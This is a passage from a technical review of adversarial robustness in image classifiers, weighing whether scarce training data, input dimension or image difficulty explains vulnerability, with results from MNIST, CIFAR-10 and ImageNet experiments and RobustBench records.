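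Zhang and colleagues state that about 50% of CIFAR-10 test images are already in blind spots. The table gives a similar figure if one counts every failure. The network misclassifies 13.0% of test images before any attack, and attacks succeed on 37.9% of the other 87.0%, or 33.0% of all test images, for a total of 46%. (A 20-step PGD attack on the same network leaves less than 50% accuracy, so about half of the images fail there too.) But by their own definition, the network must classify a blind-spot image correctly before the attack, so only the 33% qualify. Both figures count failures without measuring distance, so neither is evidence that the images fail because they are far from the training data.

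### Changing contrast and brightness

A more direct test is to move images away from the training data on purpose and see whether robustness disappears. Zhang and colleagues did this by changing every pixel value in the same way:

$$x' = \alpha x + \beta$$

On their scale, black is −0.5 and white is 0.5. An α below 1 lowers the contrast and a positive β brightens the picture. The result is still clearly a handwritten digit. They then attacked it like any other test image.

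Lower contrast trivially makes attacks easier. Multiplying every image by 0.7 also multiplies the differences between images by 0.7, so a perturbation of 0.3 becomes larger relative to the picture. Zhang and colleagues therefore also applied a stricter limit of αε, which shrinks in proportion to the contrast. The table gives their MNIST results under both limits and the brightness of the originally black background on a scale from 0 to 1.

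| α | β | Background | Clean accuracy | Attack success, limit 0.3 | Attack success, limit 0.3α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 98.2% | 9.70% | 9.70% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.05 | 98.3% | 75.20% | 15.20% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 98.5% | 93.65% | 82.50% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.10 | 98.4% | 94.85% | 52.30% |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 98.5% | 99.55% | 95.45% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.15 | 98.4% | 98.60% | 82.45% |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 98.1% | 99.95% | 99.95% |

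Accuracy on the changed digits stays near 98%, but robustness falls sharply. In the mildest case, the stricter limit cuts attack success from 75.2% to 15.2%, not far above the 9.7% for unchanged digits. In the most extreme case, it makes no difference. On Fashion-MNIST, α = 0.9 and β = 0.05 raised attack success from 6.4% to 62.6%, or to 56.0% under the stricter limit.

They repeated the test on networks trained with two methods that come with certificates, one by Wong and Kolter and one by Sinha and colleagues. The table shows attack success before and after the change to α = 0.9 and β = 0.05, which altered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point.

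| Method | Dataset | Budget | Original images | Changed images | Changed images, stricter limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and Kolter | MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.1 | 2.2% | 86.4% | 80.7% |
| Wong and Kolter | Fashion-MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.1 | 6.9% | 70.0% | 65.2% |
| Sinha and colleagues | MNIST | ℓ2, 2 | 12.2% | 58.9% | 45.6% |
| Sinha and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST | ℓ2, 2 | 31.4% | 69.1% | 62.9% |

These attacks show that a network trained for provable robustness on one set of images can still be fragile on slightly different ones. They do not disprove any certificate, because each certificate applies to only one input.

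### Why the changed digits fail

Zhang and colleagues plotted the distances for original and changed images (α = 0.7 for MNIST and 0.9 for Fashion-MNIST, with β = 0) and found the difference too small to detect reliably. Yet the attack success rate on the changed MNIST images was 98.6%, or 82.5% under the stricter limit. If distance in feature space made an image vulnerable, images at nearly the same distance should be about equally vulnerable.

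One possible reply is that the features don't capture the change. A classifier learns to ignore contrast and brightness, so two digits can have almost the same features and still differ in ways an attacker can exploit. If so, the idea of a blind spot could still hold, but distance in feature space would miss the gaps that the contrast test exposes, and the trend on unmodified test images would need another explanation.

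The MNIST results suggest a simple mechanism. An attacker who may add 0.3 to a background at 0.05 can raise it to 0.35. Sorting the attack results by the brightest level that the attacker can give the background puts the success rates in order too, across all the settings and both limits:

| Brightest background within reach | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.36–0.37 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.50 or more |
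|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 9.7% | 15.2% | 52.3% | 75.2% | 82.5% | 94–95% | 95.5% | 98.6% | over 99% |

During training, the attacker could raise the black background to at most 0.3. This seems to have made the network insensitive to background values up to about that level, and it fails soon after they exceed it. Faded pen strokes cannot be the main cause, because the strokes stay fully white in the settings with a positive β. For Wong and Kolter's MNIST network, trained with a budget of 0.1, the attack's success rate also rises with the background limit, from 2.2% when the background can reach 0.10 to about 30% at 0.15 and 86% at 0.20.

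The networks saw no digits on grey paper, so this is still a gap in the training data. But the gap is in one direction, and training on digits with varied backgrounds would probably close it easily, whereas the curse of dimensionality concerns gaps in a great many directions at once. Zhang and colleagues accept that such augmentation may remove some blind spots but argue that nobody could list all the variations in advance. The contrast test does not show whether they are right. MNIST's nearly black-and-white digits are also a poor guide to colour photographs.

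### Distance or difficulty

On the unmodified CIFAR-10 test images, attacks succeed more often on images farther from the training images, but this could be because some images are harder to classify. The last layers of a network group images by class. A picture that could be either a cat or a dog tends to lie between the groups, far from most training images of either class and close to the decision boundary, where a small change to the image changes the label. Such a picture would be distant and easy to attack even if the training set were enormous. Attacking only correctly classified images removes the hardest cases but keeps those that the network barely got right.

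The trend looks much the same whether distance is averaged over the nearest 5 training images or the nearest 1,000. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so the average distance to the nearest 1,000 measures how typical an image is of its class and is a poor guide to whether any training image is close. The trend may therefore have more to do with typicality than with local gaps in the training data. Comparing near and distant images that the network classifies with equal confidence would help to separate the two.

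### Attacks along a known manifold

Nobody can calculate how difficult a photograph really is to classify or whether a perturbed version still lies on the data manifold. Researchers can calculate both for artificial images because they write the program that draws them.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, drew the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and then shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them at random. They attacked networks trained on these letters and found that the valid image closest to each adversarial example was nearly always the original letter, so the attacks had moved almost straight off the manifold of valid images. They then built on-manifold adversarial examples by changing only the settings of the drawing program, which can tilt a letter, for instance, but cannot add noise to it. These examples were much harder to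 find.

Stutz and colleagues varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. As the number grew, test error and the success of on-manifold attacks fell together, and they concluded that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary generalization errors. The success of standard attacks barely depended on test error in ordinarily trained networks, and the two were clearly related only under adversarial training. Covering the manifold more densely thus corrects mistakes along it, but by itself does little against perturbations that lead off it. They found similar patterns in images of handwritten letters, clothing and faces, though for these they had to approximate the manifold with generative models.

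In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) trained a network on a much larger dataset of 66 million different drawings, about 50 times the number of images in ImageNet-1K. Each image is a 60-by-60 drawing of a curve, and the task is to tell whether the curve crosses itself. A program computes the correct label for every curve, including those an attacker has altered.

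| Network | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 98.75% |
| Ordinary training | Along the manifold, most effective size | 94.8% |
| Ordinary training | On pixels, ℓ2 limit 0.15 | 12.86% |
| Training with random pixel noise | On pixels, ℓ2 limit 0.15 | 92.84% |

Plentiful data made the network accurate and robust to changes along the manifold, but gave it almost no robustness to changes in the pixels. Training with random noise, which in effect thickens the manifold to include slightly perturbed drawings, removed most of this weakness, and the robustness carried over to new drawings. Dense data along the manifold is therefore not enough for robustness even in a nearly ideal case, as Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's geometry suggests.

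Kindermans and Staats also measured each drawing's difficulty independently of the network under attack, by estimating the smallest change to the drawing program's settings that would change the true label. The smallest change they tried was enough for about 6% of all test drawings, compared with 53% of those that the network misclassified without any attack. Pixel attacks on the ordinary network succeeded on both easy and difficult drawings, but the attacks that still succeeded after noise training were mostly on difficult ones.

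So a fairly robust network can fail mainly on difficult images even when training data is plentiful. Difficulty could therefore produce a trend like the one on CIFAR-10 without any scarcity, though this result does not prove that it does. Kindermans and Staats trained with noise instead of adversarial examples, and they compared failures with difficulty, not with distance to the nearest training drawing. Their attack was also weaker than is usual on CIFAR-10. An ℓ2 limit of 0.15 spread over 3,600 pixels allows a typical change of less than one brightness level, about a quarter of what the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 0.5 allows. They note that noise training had worked much less well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and they expect it to become harder as images get larger.

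### Generated images and images from other datasets

Zhang and colleagues count an earlier attack that used generated images as further evidence of blind spots. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018), the attacker uses a generator that turns random numbers and a class name into a picture. The attacker searches for numbers that produce a convincing picture of one class that the target network classifies as another. Five paid workers then label each picture, and the attack succeeds if most of them choose the intended class.

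The success rate of this attack counts only pictures that fool the network, and gives the share of them that people recognize. Against adversarially trained networks, it was 85.2% on MNIST, 84.2% on the house numbers of SVHN and 91.1% on a task of telling male from female faces. Against two networks with certified defences on MNIST, it was 86.6% and 88.8%. An attacker can therefore find valid images on which a robust network fails, but these rates don't measure how common such images are.

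The failures also differ from blind spots as Zhang and colleagues define them, because the network misclassifies the generated picture itself. Song and colleagues showed the pictures that had fooled the robust MNIST network to other networks. Three networks without certified defences labelled 93% to 95% of them correctly, and two certified networks labelled 77% and 84% correctly. If these pictures lie in gaps in the MNIST training set, those gaps were the same for every network, yet the other networks classified most of the pictures correctly. The gap alone therefore does not determine which images fail. This does not rule out the coverage explanation, because a gap may leave a network's behaviour undetermined without forcing an error.

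*Better the Devil you Know* (2019) tests attacks that start from images belonging to none of the network's classes. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, attacks that started from images in other datasets were up to four times as successful as those that started from CIFAR-10 images. On a network trained without adversarial training, the starting image made almost no difference. Adversarial training therefore seems to protect the regions around familiar images more than the rest of the input space. However, images from other datasets have no correct CIFAR-10 label, so the result provides little evidence about gaps within the set of valid images.

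### When training and test images change together

The contrast test changes only the test images. Ding and colleagues changed the training images too, so that the network was trained and tested on the same kind of image. If a mismatch between training and test images were the only problem, robustness should have stayed roughly constant.

Saturating the CIFAR-10 images pushes every pixel value towards 0 or 1. At a moderate setting, the pictures look garish but remain easy to recognize. Adversarial training on the saturated images instead of the originals raised robust accuracy from 43.2% to 79.7% and lowered clean accuracy from 85.4% to 80.0%. Pulling the values towards mid-grey lowered robust accuracy to 33.0%. Every version of the dataset had the same number of photographs of the same objects. Brightening or darkening all the images also changed robust accuracy considerably, though it hardly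 affected the clean accuracy of ordinary networks.

Saturation moves images further apart, so the raw distance from a test image to the training set goes up even as robustness improves. This is consistent with the coverage explanation, because saturation also pushes the classes apart, and the necessary spacing in Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's condition depends on the distance between classes. But it shows that absolute distance means little on its own. The distance between classes doesn't fully predict robustness either. Ding and colleagues built versions of MNIST with equal average distances between classes, and robustness still ranged from about 91% on smoothed digits to 98.6% on purely black-and-white ones.

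### Robustness under natural distribution shift

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) covers much stronger networks and includes ImageNet. It evaluated 706 robust models on images that differ systematically from the training data. Some of these images come from other collections with the same classes, such as newly gathered photographs. The rest are standard test images with added noise, blur, fog, lower contrast or similar damage. The attacks used the same norm and budget as in training.

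Robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, 20 with the ℓ2 budget, and 27 on ImageNet. Part of each drop comes from lower clean accuracy, because a network cannot be robust on an image it already misclassifies. For the strongest CIFAR-10 network in the comparison, clean accuracy fell from 93.2% to 76.0% and robust accuracy from 70.7% to 44.4%. Attacks therefore succeeded on about 24% of the original images that the network classified correctly, and on about 42% of the shifted ones. For an older network trained with TRADES, the rates were 38% and 52%. So robustness carries over to unfamiliar images less well than accuracy does, as the coverage explanation requires.

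These tests change more than distance. Fog and blur hide parts of the object, which makes the image harder for any classifier. Lower contrast brings images closer together while the budget stays the same, a problem the blind-spot study corrects with the stricter limit αε. On CIFAR-10, lower contrast reduced robust accuracy by 32 points, far more than the average shift did.

Li and colleagues also found that robust accuracy under most shifts rises almost linearly with robust accuracy on the original test set. Extending the line for ImageNet suggests that even a network with perfect robust accuracy on the original test images would reach only 43% on the shifted ones. That is a long extrapolation, since no existing network comes close to perfect, but the slopes are informative without it. Under fog, a gain of ten points in robust accuracy on the original images corresponds to a gain of only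 about one point on foggy ones.

These results concern images from a different distribution. Zhang and colleagues make the stronger claim that adversarial training has had limited success on ImageNet because many of its own test images lie far from the training set. They ran no ImageNet experiment, so they are extrapolating from the trend on smaller images. The average drops in *OODRobustBench* cannot confirm the claim because they compare whole datasets, not near and distant images within one test set.

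## Which dimension matters: pixels or intrinsic degrees of freedom

All three explanations involve high dimension, but they differ in which dimension matters. In the coverage explanation, the number of images needed to cover the data manifold depends on its intrinsic dimension k, and the ambient dimension d matters only for perturbations that lead off the manifold. Most of the inevitability theorems depend on d. If the fault lies in how networks learn, k, d, or the dimension of the region that a network assigns to a class could matter.

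Changing an image's resolution helps separate the effect of pixel count from that of intrinsic degrees of freedom. A large photograph of a truck has many more pixels than a thumbnail of it, but the truck can vary in much the same ways in both. If vulnerability rises with resolution, the number of pixels is probably responsible, though researchers have to estimate k, the number of intrinsic degrees of freedom, to check that it stays the same.

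### Estimating intrinsic dimension from neighbours

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, developed the two-nearest-neighbour method that Salvatore and colleagues applied to class regions. Its formula follows from comparing volumes. Let r₁ and r₂ be the distances from an image to its two nearest neighbours, and suppose that images are spread evenly through a k-dimensional region. The ball that reaches to the second neighbour has one image inside it, the first neighbour, which is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball. A ball with a radius μ times smaller has μ^(−k) of the volume, so

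$$P\!\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > \mu\right) = \mu^{-k}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad -\ln\big(1-F(\mu)\big) = k \ln \mu$$

where F(μ) is the share of images whose ratio is at most μ. If one plots the left side of the second equation against ln μ, the points should lie on a straight line through the origin, and its slope is k.

Here is an invented example with five images, sorted by their ratios:

| Ratio r₂/r₁ | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.09 | 1.15 |
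|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of images at or below this ratio | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| x = ln(ratio) | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.086 | 0.140 |
| y = −ln(1 − share) | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 1.61 | undefined |

The best-fitting line through the origin has slope Σxy/Σx². For the first four images, this is 0.192/0.00994, or about 19. High dimensions are hard to tell apart with this method because the median ratio differs little between them. It is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.035 in 20 and 1.017 in 40.

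A related method uses the m nearest neighbours of each of n images:

$$\hat{k} = \left[\frac{1}{n(m-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m-1}\ln\frac{r_m(x_i)}{r_j(x_i)}\right]^{-1}$$

This is the maximum-likelihood estimate of k, the value that makes the observed distances most probable. Using more neighbours makes the estimate steadier but covers a wider area, where the images are less likely to be evenly spread.

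### Estimates for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) applied the maximum-likelihood method to several datasets, using between 3 and 20 neighbours. The table shows its results alongside more recent ones.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood (Pope and colleagues) | 7–13 | 13–26 | 26–43 |
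| Two neighbours (Pope and colleagues) | 15 | 11 | not measured |
| Two neighbours (Haldar and colleagues) | 15 | 32 | 29–31 (dogs and churches) |
| Maximum likelihood (Haldar and colleagues) | 13 | 28 | 21–23 (dogs and churches) |
| Two neighbours, one class at a time (Salvatore and colleagues) | not measured | about 20–24 | not measured |

All of these estimates are tiny compared with the number of pixel values, but they differ considerably. The two-neighbour method gave 11 for CIFAR-10 in one study and 32 in another. Pope and colleagues preferred maximum likelihood because the alternatives, one of which gave 96 for CIFAR-10, did badly on generated images of controlled dimension.

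Halving the distance from a new image to the nearest training image takes about 8,000 times as much data if k is 13 and about 67 million times as much if k is 26.

### Why the estimates run low

Both methods rely on neighbours being close enough that the images around them are evenly spread, but in high dimensions neighbours are far apart. If 50,000 points were scattered evenly through a 20-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the volume formula would put the nearest neighbour about 0.7 away. A ball of that radius extends outside the cube even when centred in the middle, so part of the ball is empty. The number of neighbours therefore grows more slowly with distance than it should, and the estimate comes out too low. The number of samples needed to avoid this grows exponentially with k, so the curse of dimensionality also affects estimates of dimension.

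Weak variation is also easy to miss. If images vary in some direction by much less than the distance between neighbours, that variation hardly affects the distances.

Pope and colleagues tested their method on 10,000 pictures of basenji dogs from a generative network. They let some of the network's 128 input numbers vary and fixed the rest at zero, so the true dimension could not exceed the number of free inputs. With five neighbours, the estimates were:

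| Free inputs | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated dimension | 4.1 | 9.3 | 15.7 | 23.5 | 28.7 | 28.5 |

The estimates are accurate up to about 16 dimensions and then level off. The generator may not use all of its inputs, which would make the true dimension lower than 128. In a second test without this problem, Pope and colleagues added random noise with 2,560 independent dimensions to CIFAR-10, and the estimate rose only to between 136 and 197. With 256 dimensions of noise, the estimate was between 20 and 28, not far above the 13 to 21 for the original images with similar settings.

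The estimate of about 20 dimensions is therefore best read as a lower bound. It probably counts the main ways in which images differ and misses many subtler ones. Data of much higher dimension can also produce a low estimate, so the result cannot confirm Salvatore and colleagues' view that the samples of natural images are large enough for a reliable estimate. Facco and colleagues suggest repeating the estimate on random subsets of different sizes and looking for a range of sizes over which it stays constant.

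A low estimate of intrinsic dimension can still be useful for predicting the effect of modest increases in dataset size. It describes how the number of neighbours grows with distance at the current spacing between images, which determines how much closer the nearest image gets when the dataset doubles. With larger increases, subtler variation starts to matter, and the distance to the nearest image should shrink more slowly than the estimate implies.

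### Adding pixels without adding information

Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits from 28 to 56 and 112 pixels across by replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones, which adds dimensions but no information. They proved that this enlargement leaves the best achievable robustness essentially unchanged. If every classifier can be fooled on some share of the small images by an ℓ2 perturbation of length ε, then every classifier can be fooled on at least that share of the images enlarged to b times the width by a perturbation of length bε, and the reverse also holds.

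A classifier for the enlarged digits can average each block and pass the result to a classifier for small digits. Averaging reduces the length of any perturbation by a factor of at least b, so the combined classifier withstands perturbations b times as large as the small-digit classifier can.

Ordinary networks did not find this solution, and they became much easier to fool as the digits grew. Adversarially trained networks withstood perturbations twice as long each time the width doubled, as the theorem predicts for the best classifiers.

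Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, explain why ordinary networks get worse. Before training, a neuron with d inputs usually has random weights of typical size 1/√d. This keeps its output at a similar size whatever d is. But an ℓ∞ attacker can shift every input by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight, which changes the output by about

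$$\varepsilon \times d \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \varepsilon\sqrt{d}$$

They proved that the same growth occurs in untrained deep networks of many common designs, including convolutional ones. To test whether it also occurs after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained networks with the same number of weights at each size. Going from 32 to 256 pixels per side multiplies d by 64, so the theory predicts an eightfold increase in sensitivity.

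After ordinary training, sensitivity still grew in proportion to √d, and attacks succeeded more often on larger images. Clean accuracy was the same at every size. PGD adversarial training weakened the trend and, when strong enough, removed it, but accuracy began to fall at about the same strength. The attacks were very weak, with a budget of 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fortieth of the usual 8/255.

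Network design also affects robustness. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that networks with average-pooling layers, which average small blocks of values, were more robust than networks that shrink the image by skipping positions. The benefit was smaller than their theory predicted because training increased the pooled networks' sensitivity.

Haldar and colleagues added pixels that carry no information by putting a plain grey border around MNIST digits. The border leaves the distance between any two images unchanged, so it cannot affect a neighbour-based estimate of k. A border three pixels wide raises d from 784 to 1,156. Ordinary networks became easier to fool as the border widened, although the ℓ2 length of the perturbation needed eventually levelled off. The same happened with ℓ∞ attacks on Fashion-MNIST.

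The border is the same in every training image, so ordinary training does little to reduce a network's sensitivity to changes there. In Haldar and colleagues' theory for two-layer networks, the ℓ∞ perturbation needed to fool the network through such unused directions shrinks towards zero as the gap d − k grows.

Their simulations also varied the intrinsic dimension k while holding d at 2,000. Ordinary networks became *more* robust as k rose, contrary to what the coverage explanation might suggest. However, the classes also moved further apart as k rose, so these simulations do not isolate the effect of intrinsic dimension.

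### Comparing budgets across resolutions

Whether larger images are more vulnerable depends partly on how one measures the attack. An attacker who may change each of d values by ε can produce a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of ε√d. For the usual budgets this gives

$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 1.7 \;\;\text{(CIFAR-10)} \qquad\qquad \frac{4}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 6.1 \;\;\text{(ImageNet)}$$

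The ImageNet attacker can change each pixel value by only half as much, but its total perturbation can be 3.5 times as long in ℓ2 norm. We therefore cannot attribute a difference in robust accuracy between the two datasets to dimension alone. ImageNet also has 100 times as many classes, which further complicates the comparison.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues recommend keeping the change per value constant, which means increasing ℓ2 budgets in proportion to √d. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 would become 3.5 on ImageNet. This scaling suits enlarged images, since the best classifier can withstand longer perturbations on them. It also accounts for the √d trend, because in their theory an untrained network's sensitivity to a perturbation of fixed ℓ2 length does not depend on image size, so larger images are more vulnerable only because the ℓ2 budget grows. With a fixed ℓ2 budget, the same networks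 would look about equally robust at every size, although those for larger images would be further from the best possible robustness.

Two perturbations that change each pixel value by the same amount may not be equally visible. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that a perturbation size of 8/255 is unrealistically strong on CIFAR-10, because people and simple detection programs can spot nearly all the altered images. It also finds that gradient-based attacks become easier to detect as resolution rises, and concludes that results on small images do not carry over well to larger ones.

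### Real photographs at several resolutions

Copying pixels and adding grey borders are artificial ways to increase an image's pixel count. Extra pixels in a real photograph show finer detail, which may help a network or give an attacker more to exploit.

Haldar and colleagues used ImageNet photographs of dogs and churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels across. The number of values per image rose 25-fold, from 12,288 to 307,200, while the two-neighbour estimate of the intrinsic dimension k rose only from 28.9 to 31.3. They trained 30 ordinary networks at each size and attacked them with ℓ∞ budgets of up to 16/255. Robust accuracy was lower at higher resolutions, in line with the results for padded digits.

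Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran a much larger test with 192 networks, covering four network designs and four training or defence methods. They shrank photographs of seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels. For the AI-generated pictures, the networks had to identify which of ten generators had made each one. For each network, they found the mean squared change per value enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

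The table shows by what factor the mean squared change fell between 64 and 400 pixels per side. If the networks did as well as the best classifiers of artificially enlarged images, it would stay the same at every resolution. If the perturbation's ℓ2 length stayed the same, the mean squared change would fall by a factor of 39, because the perturbation would be spread over 39 times as many values.

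| Network | Food, ordinary training | Food, adversarial training | AI pictures, ordinary training | AI pictures, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 28 | 14 | 92 | 342 |
| ResNet-50 | 8 | 6 | 132 | 235 |
| EfficientNet | 14 | 13 | 8 | 23 |
| Classifier on CLIP features | 7 | 5 | 26 | 26 |

On the food photographs, every network falls between the two reference points. A typical change of 4.5 brightness levels per value could fool the most robust network, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, at 64 pixels, while 1.9 levels were enough at 400 pixels. The ℓ2 length of that change rose from about 2.0 to 5.2. At the larger size, the network was therefore less robust when measured by change per value but more robust when measured by ℓ2 length.

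The result was clearer for the AI-generated pictures. In four of the eight cases the factor is far above 39, so the networks became more fragile in ℓ2 length as well. Generators may leave faint traces in fine detail, which shrinking a picture would blur. If so, the networks at 400 pixels could rely on fragile features that were missing at 64 pixels, and the pictures did not have the same content at every size.

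Adversarial training made networks harder to fool at every resolution, but it did not remove the effect of resolution. It weakened that effect somewhat on the food photographs and mostly strengthened it on the AI-generated pictures. This seems to conflict with the results on enlarged digits and CIFAR-10 images. One possible reason is that a network can average copied pixels without losing information, while fine detail in a photograph also carries information about the class.

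The training method may be another reason. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues stopped each training attack as soon as the network's classification changed, so their networks learned from images just across the decision boundary rather than from the worst perturbations within a fixed size limit. This may have made the networks less robust than the usual method would have.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also used real high-resolution images, about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 broad classes at 256 pixels. Ordinary networks were again more vulnerable at higher resolutions, but PGD training gave a much better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability on the full-size photographs than on shrunken ones. The trade-off can be better even if larger images are easier to attack at a given level of training, because a network that starts with higher accuracy can trade some of it for robustness.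 Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' measure leaves out this advantage, since it counts only images the network classifies correctly before an attack.

### Ordinary and adversarially trained networks

For ordinary networks, the evidence suggests that robustness depends on the number of pixels, or more exactly on the gap between ambient and intrinsic dimension. Grey borders and copied pixels make these networks more fragile without adding new ways for images to vary. Kindermans and Staats' result with plentiful training drawings suggests that more photographs would probably not help much.

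The number of pixels alone matters much less for adversarially trained networks. Shafahi and colleagues compared CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 values per image, to MNIST digits enlarged to 3,136 values. Both datasets have ten classes, yet networks trained on CIFAR-10 were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater complexity of the CIFAR-10 images, and the estimates of intrinsic dimension, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 7 to 13 for MNIST, are consistent with that explanation.

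This comparison is weak evidence because the datasets differ in many other ways, including pixel saturation, which strongly affected robustness in Ding and colleagues' experiments.

Pope and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment, but they used only ordinary training and measured only clean accuracy. They trained networks to distinguish generated pictures of basenjis and beagles. When they kept the pictures 32 pixels wide and increased the number of free inputs to the generator from 16 to 128, the networks needed more training images to reach the same test error. When they kept 128 free inputs and increased the width of the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels, the number of images needed hardly changed. In this experiment, the amount of data needed for clean accuracy therefore depended on intrinsic dimension and hardly at all on the number of pixels. The experiment did not test whether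 the same holds for robust accuracy, which is the question that matters for the coverage explanation.

The number of pixels may matter more for robustness. Haldar and colleagues point out that adversarial training replaces each image with a small ball of perturbed versions that extends in all d directions. This closes the gap between ambient and intrinsic dimension, but it gives the network a much higher-dimensional set to learn, which should take more examples. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's argument about the tube around the manifold has the same implication.

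Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found some evidence of this in trained networks. Sensitivity to perturbations was much higher on test images than on training images, and the difference grew in proportion to √d. They suggest that away from the training images, networks may return towards the sensitivity they had before training. If so, the variety of images determines how many places lack a nearby training image, and the number of pixels affects how fragile the network is there.

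## Does more training data close the gap on CIFAR-10?

If scarce data stops classifiers from being robust on new images, training on more images should help. CIFAR-10 has the longest record for checking this, because RobustBench lists networks going back to 2017, all tested with AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255.

### The record and where the extra images came from

CIFAR-10 is a small labelled subset of a collection called 80 Million Tiny Images. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) also trained on unlabelled pictures from the rest of the collection, using labels predicted by an ordinary classifier. Their network reached 59.53% robust accuracy, compared with 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network, but the two networks also differed in other ways. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial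 Examples* (2020) gives a cleaner comparison by using one network design, which reached 57.14% robust accuracy when trained on the original images alone and 65.87% with extra photographs.

The collection's creators later withdrew it because it contained offensive images, and researchers turned to generated pictures. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) used a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. They trained it only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, then trained a classifier on those images plus 100 million generated ones. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) got better results with 50 million images from a newer diffusion model. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson,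 Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used 300 million images from three generators.

| Year | Extra training images | Weights in the network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | None | 46 million | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Unlabelled photographs | 36 million | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | None | 267 million | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 | Photographs | 267 million | 91.10% | 65.87% |
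| 2021 | 100 million generated | 267 million | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million generated | 267 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated | 366 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2025 | 50 million generated | 302 million | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Bartoldson and colleagues' network was still first on RobustBench in April 2026. A modified version, MeanSparse, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the modification lowered this to 73.10%. The ranking no longer covers the whole field. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 robust networks in this category, none published after 2024.

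The last row of the table comes from outside RobustBench. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, presented in 2025, replaced the usual convolutional network with a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into small patches and learns how they relate to each other. (The paper gives the result as 74.97% in its summary and 74.94% in its detailed table.)

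Extra images have been essential to this progress. RobustBench lists no network above 58.1% that trained on the original 50,000 images alone.

### Robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues found that robust test accuracy peaks partway through training, an effect called robust overfitting. Scarce data would explain it. A large network can learn to resist attacks on each of the 50,000 training images separately, using details unique to that image, which doesn't help it on other images. If scarce data is the cause, adding training images while keeping everything else the same should make the effect disappear.

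Wang and colleagues ran this experiment with a network of 36 million weights, trained for 400 epochs in each run. Each epoch used 50,000 images, 15,000 original and 35,000 generated, so every run took the same amount of computation regardless of the size of the generated collection. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the best point of each run and at the end.

| Generated images | Clean accuracy (best) | Robust accuracy (best) | Robust accuracy (end) |
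|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 50,000 | 86.2% | 55.7% | 48.9% |
| 100,000 | 88.2% | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 89.7% | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 500,000 | 90.8% | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 91.1% | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 10 million | 91.3% | 64.2% | 64.3% |
| 50 million | 91.2% | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Without generated images, the training loss fell almost to zero, so the network withstood nearly every attack on the training images, but its accuracy on test images under PGD was 46.5%. Wang and colleagues describe the gap as nearly 60 points, but with that test accuracy it cannot exceed 53.5. As they added generated images, accuracy fell on the training images and rose on the test images, narrowing the gap. With 500,000 or more generated images, the network no longer showed robust overfitting.

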